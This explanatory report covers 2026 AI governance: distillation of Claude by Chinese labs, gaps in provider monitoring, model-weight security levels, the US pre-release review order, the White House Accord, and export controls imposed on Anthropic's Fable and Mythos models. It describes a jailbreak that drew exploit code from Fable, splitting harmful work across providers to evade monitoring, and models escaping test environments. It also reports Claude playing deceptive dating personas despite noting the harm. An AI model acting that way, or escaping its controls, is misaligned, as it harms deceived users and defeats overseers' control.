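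Moonshot's accounts would have stayed under almost any quota. They sent almost 300,000 requests in the ten-day period in the table, an average of fewer than six a day per account. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, which is easier to notice. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and close them all at once. This takes longer than banning accounts one at a time, and the copying continues in the meantime.

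Anthropic also tries to make the answers less useful for training by now showing customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. This works even against accounts that nobody has identified, but honest developers lose a way to find out why the model made a mistake. Strong filters can deter copying too. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. But Anthropic's own experiments suggest that filters on dangerous subjects have a limit, because a model can gain dangerous abilities by learning to reason better in general from a stronger model's answers, even if few of them concern biology or hacking.

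The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. China's commerce ministry said similar accusations by US officials have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

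Outsiders can't check Anthropic's evidence, which is mostly in its own logs. In February, the company said it had matched network addresses and other data to the laboratories, in some cases to individual employees, and that other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals' models as copies. However, Tian's reply doesn't address the fake accounts, which are the core of the complaint, and none of the accused companies appears to have offered another explanation for them. The accusation of large-scale copying is therefore credible, though the exact totals are less certain.

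### What monitoring misses

Some harmful projects consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Anthropic found a Chinese company that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions for Claude to play the characters resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that the company was deceiving people for money. In a few cases, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the character.

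The company also used other developers' models for separate jobs, such as creating photographs, so each provider saw only part of the work. An attacker could similarly ask one company's model to explain a network protocol, another's to write a program that uses it, and an open-weight model to turn the program into a weapon. Providers can exchange information about accounts they have already identified, as Anthropic did here, but nobody combines all their logs to look for such projects. A provider also cannot see what a customer does with an answer, such as whether a list of a company's suppliers goes to a sales team or to a gang choosing its next target.

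The obvious remedy is to collect more data and share it more widely, but this reduces users' privacy. Anthropic looked for dangerous biology in 30 days of activity connected with state institutions in hostile countries. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, so most of the scientists involved had done nothing to justify the scrutiny.

Monitoring can reach people who never chose the provider. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. While investigating this, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database. It also found surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, submitted by a user it believes was connected to the Chinese army. Such discoveries may be valuable to Western governments, but the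 same monitoring can also expose a journalist's sources or a hospital's patients. For most uses, a provider should read individual conversations only after an automatic flag or a specific complaint, and should record who read them. Broader searches are easier to justify for the few models that could help someone cause mass casualties.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights bypasses all of the provider's steps, from login to appeal, and gets an exact copy of the model rather than the imitation that distillation produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing an employee and breaking into a network. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

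| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's intelligence service, in a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
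| SL5 | The same service, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's advice includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hardening every program that can read them. Because the weights files are so large, a provider can also slow down theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. At one megabyte per second, a server could still send out hundreds of pages of answers every second, but a thief would need about 18 days to copy K3. That gives the security team time to notice, though the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

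Anthropic uses limits of this kind. It introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and said they included more than 100 security controls and should stop criminal gangs and most other attackers outside government. It excluded the most capable states and some sophisticated insiders from this claim. This level of protection is close to SL3, but weaker against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends controls roughly equal to SL2 for models that reach its cyber threshold, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what the company has achieved. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists its own controls and does not set a RAND level. No leading provider appears to have publicly claimed SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024 without further research and help from national security agencies.

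RAND measured attackers by the people and money they could use, but AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that AI now lets attackers do more with the same resources. Ten criminals with a million dollars can therefore probably attempt more than RAND assumed, so a provider that reached SL3 against the gangs of 2024 needs to test its defences again with current models. Selling a model through several clouds makes its weights harder to protect, because each cloud needs its own copy and a thief can target the one with the weakest protection.

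## How the US government reviews models before release

In 2026 the US government began to take part in deciding when providers release models that they keep on their own servers. It had already tested some models before release, and in May the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements did not include classified tests by the intelligence agencies, which the administration decided to add after Anthropic revealed in April how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary review of the strongest models. By the end of the month, before the review had any rules, OpenAI had limited the launch of a model at the government's request.

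### The order of 2 June

Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar order in May because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. That draft was nearly identical to the order he later signed, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main difference was how long the government could have exclusive access to a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days.

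Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to create classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and to set a threshold beyond which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

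The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order has no rule for who decides if the developer and the government disagree on a partner.

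If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of power companies and hospitals on 1 March 2027, the government could begin testing it on 30 January. The May draft would have let testing begin on 1 December 2026, and the 14-day version on 15 February 2027. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Because the order doesn't set how long the partner stage lasts, the public could get the model much more than a month after the government first does.

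Formally, the developer can end that wait at any time. The order states that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto and that developers still decided when to release their models publicly.

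That is a fair reading of section 3, but the clause restricts only that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order, though it could decline to take part.

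Early access also creates a security problem for the developer. Government testers can send requests through an interface without the weights being moved, but if they need to run the model on a classified network, there is another copy that could be stolen. The order requires the framework to include rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and WilmerHale expected the handling of weights to need careful negotiation.

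Section 3 covers only release. It doesn't address customers that later fine-tune a covered model or give it new tools, so the vendor behind the hospital's chatbot could do either without federal review. The order also tries to widen access by directing CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital could benefit if it can get the staff to use such a model.

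### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. Instead, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government had then asked for a limited start. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post and said OpenAI was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Both statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model generally the next day, ending a 13-day restriction.

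The table compares this launch with the procedure in the order, which the agencies did not have to complete until the beginning of August.

| Step | What the order provides | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests | No public designation |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | OpenAI showed the government the models' capabilities before launch; it is not clear for how long |
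| Choice of partners | Developer and government choose together | About 20 customers, with the government's approval |
| Public release | Developer decides | OpenAI waited for the administration's agreement |

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the 20 customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted them. OpenAI kept the final decision only if it shared the list for information rather than for approval. Altman's post and the wait for approval suggest that OpenAI treated the government's answer as decisive, although nobody had cited a law that required it to.

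The Commerce Department had used compulsory powers against Anthropic two weeks earlier, so OpenAI also had reason to worry that refusing the department's request might lead to something worse than a limited launch. The request was therefore not voluntary in the ordinary sense, though outsiders cannot tell whether the threat mattered more to OpenAI than its own security concerns or its wish for good relations with the government.

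Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration's decisions had no law or settled process behind them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, similarly told Politico, in comments reproduced by PYMNTS, that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Some on the right agreed with these Democratic critics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours technological progress, argued on the day of the limited launch that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval regime.

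The 13-day wait was a minor inconvenience for most customers. The uncertainty probably did OpenAI more harm, because a company can plan around a fixed 30-day review but can't tell its customers when a product will arrive if the date depends on an official who applies no published standard. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the government had released none of the procedures, standards or definitions that would apply.

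### Gold Eagle

The executive order also created Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. Capable models find flaws quickly, but companies that scan the same program separately may all report the same flaw and miss a worse one. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

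In July, CNBC reported that the White House would also use Gold Eagle to approve lists of partners who get new models early. That would have made Gold Eagle a standing body for deciding access. The White House denied the report.

The text of the order supports the denial. Section 2, which sets up the clearinghouse, concerns the defence of computer systems and contains no provision for approving anyone's access to an unreleased model. Section 3 covers the choice of partners as part of the release framework. WilmerHale treats the two sections as separate components, and The Next Web describes them as companion pieces, with Gold Eagle finding vulnerabilities and the framework determining which models need a government review.

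However, the text doesn't determine how officials work in practice. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have a role in both programmes, and the infrastructure operators in Gold Eagle are obvious candidates for early access. Officials could pick early-access partners from Gold Eagle's members without giving the clearinghouse any formal power. If that happened often, a power company might have to join Gold Eagle to have a realistic chance of early access. There is no good public evidence that this has happened, so it is sensible to assume that Gold Eagle handles flaws and does not control access to models.

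### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only companies in the process would see the details.

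The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified, and that the administration was talking to many more companies than the three that had seen the draft. The order does not require the administration to publish the framework, so withholding it was within the administration's rights.

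There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers can train on a published test, deliberately or not, and its score then means little. OpenAI had this concern about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. A list of the attacks that worry the NSA might also help a foreign intelligence service. Neither reason applies to the rules on how long a review lasts, who chooses the partners or how a developer can contest a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. He is right about the procedural rules, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

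Secrecy disadvantages small developers the most. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, but a small company has to approach the government before it knows what it is agreeing to, while its larger competitors can use the rules to plan a launch.

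The framework would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This would spare their developers some paperwork, though most cheap models would presumably fall below the threshold anyway. But low cost is a poor indicator of low risk. Early review is also more useful for an open model than for a hosted one with the same abilities, because a developer can't recall open weights. An American review would have limited reach over the strongest open models, since most come from Chinese companies that have no reason to volunteer.

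It was also unclear in August whether any foreign government, even an ally, could count as a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this among the questions that the unpublished framework left open, along with which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The UK's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so the framework has not stopped every foreign government from testing models before release.

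The public may also have lost a source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. CAISI's findings on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did appear in July, but the government's assessment of GPT-5.6 was not public.

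In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress needed it because they were writing their own rules for frontier models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's article appeared.

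### Which models went through the review

The government has not published a list of covered models, and officials have been reluctant to name even the companies involved. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which developers were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders have to infer what they can from the companies' launches.

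On 21 July, while the framework was still incomplete, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The company's next major launch is harder to interpret. On 30 September, Google said it would release Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a limited group for the time being (AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). It made the model available to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)).

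Argon's staged release is weak evidence of a federal review. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6, and the release followed the order's sequence of selected users first and the public later. But Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, before the order existed, and Google may likewise have acted on its own initiative. Neither announcement shows when the government first had Argon or whether the NSA designated it as covered.

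OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the White House finished the framework. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, so the threshold probably covers it if it covers any model. The delays and restrictions OpenAI has described came from its own safety rules. The government may have asked for some of them, or looked at OpenAI's measures and decided they were enough.

The public does not know how many models completed the review in the autumn, how long it took or what the developers changed as a result. The review did not keep the strongest American models off the market for long, since OpenAI and Google both put theirs on general sale. That is evidence against the idea that the administration routinely blocks releases, but it doesn't show that the review achieved anything. A useful review would sometimes lead a developer to repair a safeguard or postpone a launch,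 and the government could report such changes without revealing the test that prompted them.

### The White House Accord

While the framework stayed secret, the administration published a second agreement with the industry. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their test environments and, in some cases, entered other organisations' systems.

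*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models don't break into systems in ways it did not intend. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes.

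The accord covers more risks than the June order, whose threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. It also includes biological and chemical dangers and the model's own unintended actions. But it is weaker in that it gives no government agency a role in testing.

Its first deadlines came two months later. A White House task force on AI had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, its leaders met the six companies and agreed on dates:

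- By 31 December 2026, each company must set up its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, each company must write standards for its internal controls and set up the independent committee that will review how it carries out the accord.

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must finish the standards that the auditors will check. This may do little harm if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be partly judging their own work. The parties have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls should monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Semafor report. An auditor could find that all of a company's controls work even though none of them monitors the most dangerous area.

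A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord's text, the government might eventually turn the measures into law.

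The accord contains no rule about access. None of its four layers determines who may use a model, which customers a provider must vet, or whether a developer may publish weights or offer fine-tuning. A company can comply fully while opening its strongest model to everyone on the first day, or while refusing a model to every small bank and hospital.

It could still affect access indirectly. If an auditor found that a company's classifiers miss a common type of attack, the board committee would have a written warning, and its members would find it hard to defend a general release before the company fixed the problem. This would improve on a system in which executives hear about weaknesses only from their own staff. But each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. How well the arrangement works will depend heavily on how independent the auditors and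 committee members are, and there is no evidence on that yet.

### Is it a licensing system?

The administration presents its approach as a way to get security without heavy regulation. The order's opening section says that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with industry so that the best and most secure technology reaches defenders quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places the order in a series of measures that removed what it calls harmful Biden-era rules. Flexibility also has practical value, because models improve within months and officials can change a classified test much faster than Congress can amend a law. A company may also show more to an agency it has chosen to work with than to a regulator it expects to face in court.

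The Center for American Progress argues that the review is voluntary in name only. It says the administration now sets the standards for new models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, an administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he has invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders would not know if the rules were secret.

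Licensing is a good description of what happened with GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI had a finished product, wanted to sell it, and waited until the government agreed. In some ways the company was worse off than an applicant for an ordinary licence, who can usually read the criteria, demand reasons for a refusal and appeal. The comparison is unproven for the system since August, because no company has said publicly that it needed permission for the autumn launches. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make review mandatory, which would at least put the criteria in public law.

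Stratfor raises a different objection, that restrictions on release could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers an advantage. So far, the delays have been too short for this to matter much. The leading closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones in cyber ability, and the GPT-5.6 restriction used up 13 days of that lead. The delays would matter more if reviews regularly took the full 30 days and a long partner stage followed, particularly if there were few partners and most defenders had to wait.

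The danger of favouritism is more serious, and the government could reduce it with little effort and without revealing the NSA's tests. After each public release, it could publish the names of the partners that had the model early, the review's start and end dates, and any restrictions officials requested. A bank that was left out could then see whether a competitor had received the model first.

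## How export law was used to cut off access to a model

The federal review is formally voluntary, but the US government also has compulsory powers. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used one of these powers to order the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Lawyers still disagree about whether the department had the power to issue the order.

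### From 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos to selected defenders. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

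On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. He gave no details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its older models stayed available.

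More than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the decision. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The questions included whether rival models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

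On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic again give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he dropped the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

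Access to Mythos returned more slowly. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about restoring the model to its other partners, at home and abroad. So officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos even after the legal requirement ended.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

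The company also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, and assign its own staff to help them.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on security.
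- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of its existing work. But when Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he mentioned that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. It is reasonable to see the commitments as part of what Anthropic gave in exchange for getting the models back, although neither side appears to have published an agreement that makes them binding.

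### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

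Anthropic said that the flaws Fable found were minor and that the demonstration the company had seen involved flaws that were already known. When it gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

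A user can defeat a safeguard and still get nothing dangerous. Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A user who gets slightly past the classifier therefore usually reaches routine security work. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious, and nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June.

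Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at the AI security company Corridor, organised the experts' letter. It described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos said that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs. He thinks it stands out because it can search a huge program for hours and then combine the flaws it finds into a complete working attack. Amazon had used Fable to find individual flaws and produce code demonstrating them, which other models would do without a jailbreak. It had not claimed to get a complete attack of this kind from Fable.

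The public evidence favours Anthropic and Stamos. The government has published nothing that contradicts them, and its testers reportedly thought well of the safeguards. But Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, and Amazon's report shows only what one team got Fable to do in its first days on the market. Because Fable's underlying model is Mythos, a broader bypass would have exposed much more. Stamos also went beyond his evidence when he said there was no possible national security argument for the order. He guaranteed that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that day, could do everything that had got Fable banned, but acknowledged that nobody had yet published tests of its security skills.

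Some suspect political motives because the Pentagon was already trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Senator Mark Warner pointed out in CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Stamos suggested that officials either panicked about something they did not fully understand or wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked. No public evidence settles which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

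A written standard would have made either kind of mistake harder. Stamos compared the order with grounding an aircraft, where Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do before the plane can fly again. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a technique by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure.

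### From the statute to a letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology". "Technology" roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

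BIS usually makes such rules in public, but it can also require one company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but it calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

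Lutnick's letter became public when Bloomberg obtained a copy. He relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

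Neither provision fits the order well. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reputed hacking ability gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry applies to a short list of countries, and Lutnick's order also barred people from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. The four House members wrote that the 2018 Act requires an interagency and public notice process before the department can control an emerging technology, and they asked whether it had followed that process. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

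The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa receives controlled source code from a colleague, their employer has exported it to India. The rule would no longer apply if the engineer became a permanent resident of the United States.

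### Weights, outputs and use

All of this depends on whether Anthropic would be exporting something. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the government might treat any of three things as the export.

| Object of control | Example | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic copies Mythos to a server in Frankfurt | Very probably, though BIS would still need a rule or letter that makes them a controlled item |
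| A particular output | Fable writes a working exploit for a user in Toronto | Possibly, if the exploit counts as controlled technology |
| Use of the running model | Fable shortens a discharge letter for a nurse in Toronto | Probably not under BIS's long-standing view |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, some of whom might be best able to repair a faulty safeguard. It would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights.

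When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the export regulations still contained a control on model weights, but the government was not enforcing it, and Lutnick based his order on other provisions. The control came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS formally removed the entry for weights only on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports, though many commentators, including Rozenshtein, have treated the rule as repealed since May 2025.

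Rozenshtein also suggests that some outputs could count as technology. If software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, then information someone needs to develop or use it may be controlled too, and a model's answer could contain such information. This theory avoids the difficulty with weights, because the user does receive the answer. But it can't easily justify a ban on the whole model, since most answers have nothing to do with hacking. The government would have to argue that only a complete ban was safe because Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. That argument depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the government's case looks weakest on that point.

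Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular outputs, and no controlled items that those outputs would help someone make. The essay also gives the fullest argument that using a model isn't an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but never the weights, design or source code.

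BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this. In them, the agency took the view that remote use of software or computing power is not in itself an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that position applies only if the foreign user cannot download the software and does not receive its code, a licence key or any controlled technology. The nurse in Toronto easily meets these conditions. Someone who gets a working exploit might not, so whether there is an export may again depend on the model's outputs.

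The Commerce Department could answer that distillation makes use equivalent to release, because a laboratory that asks a model enough questions can train an imitation of it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code, which people write, from its object code, which a computer runs, yet the definition of a deemed export leaves object code out. If the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make sharing a model's answers a release.

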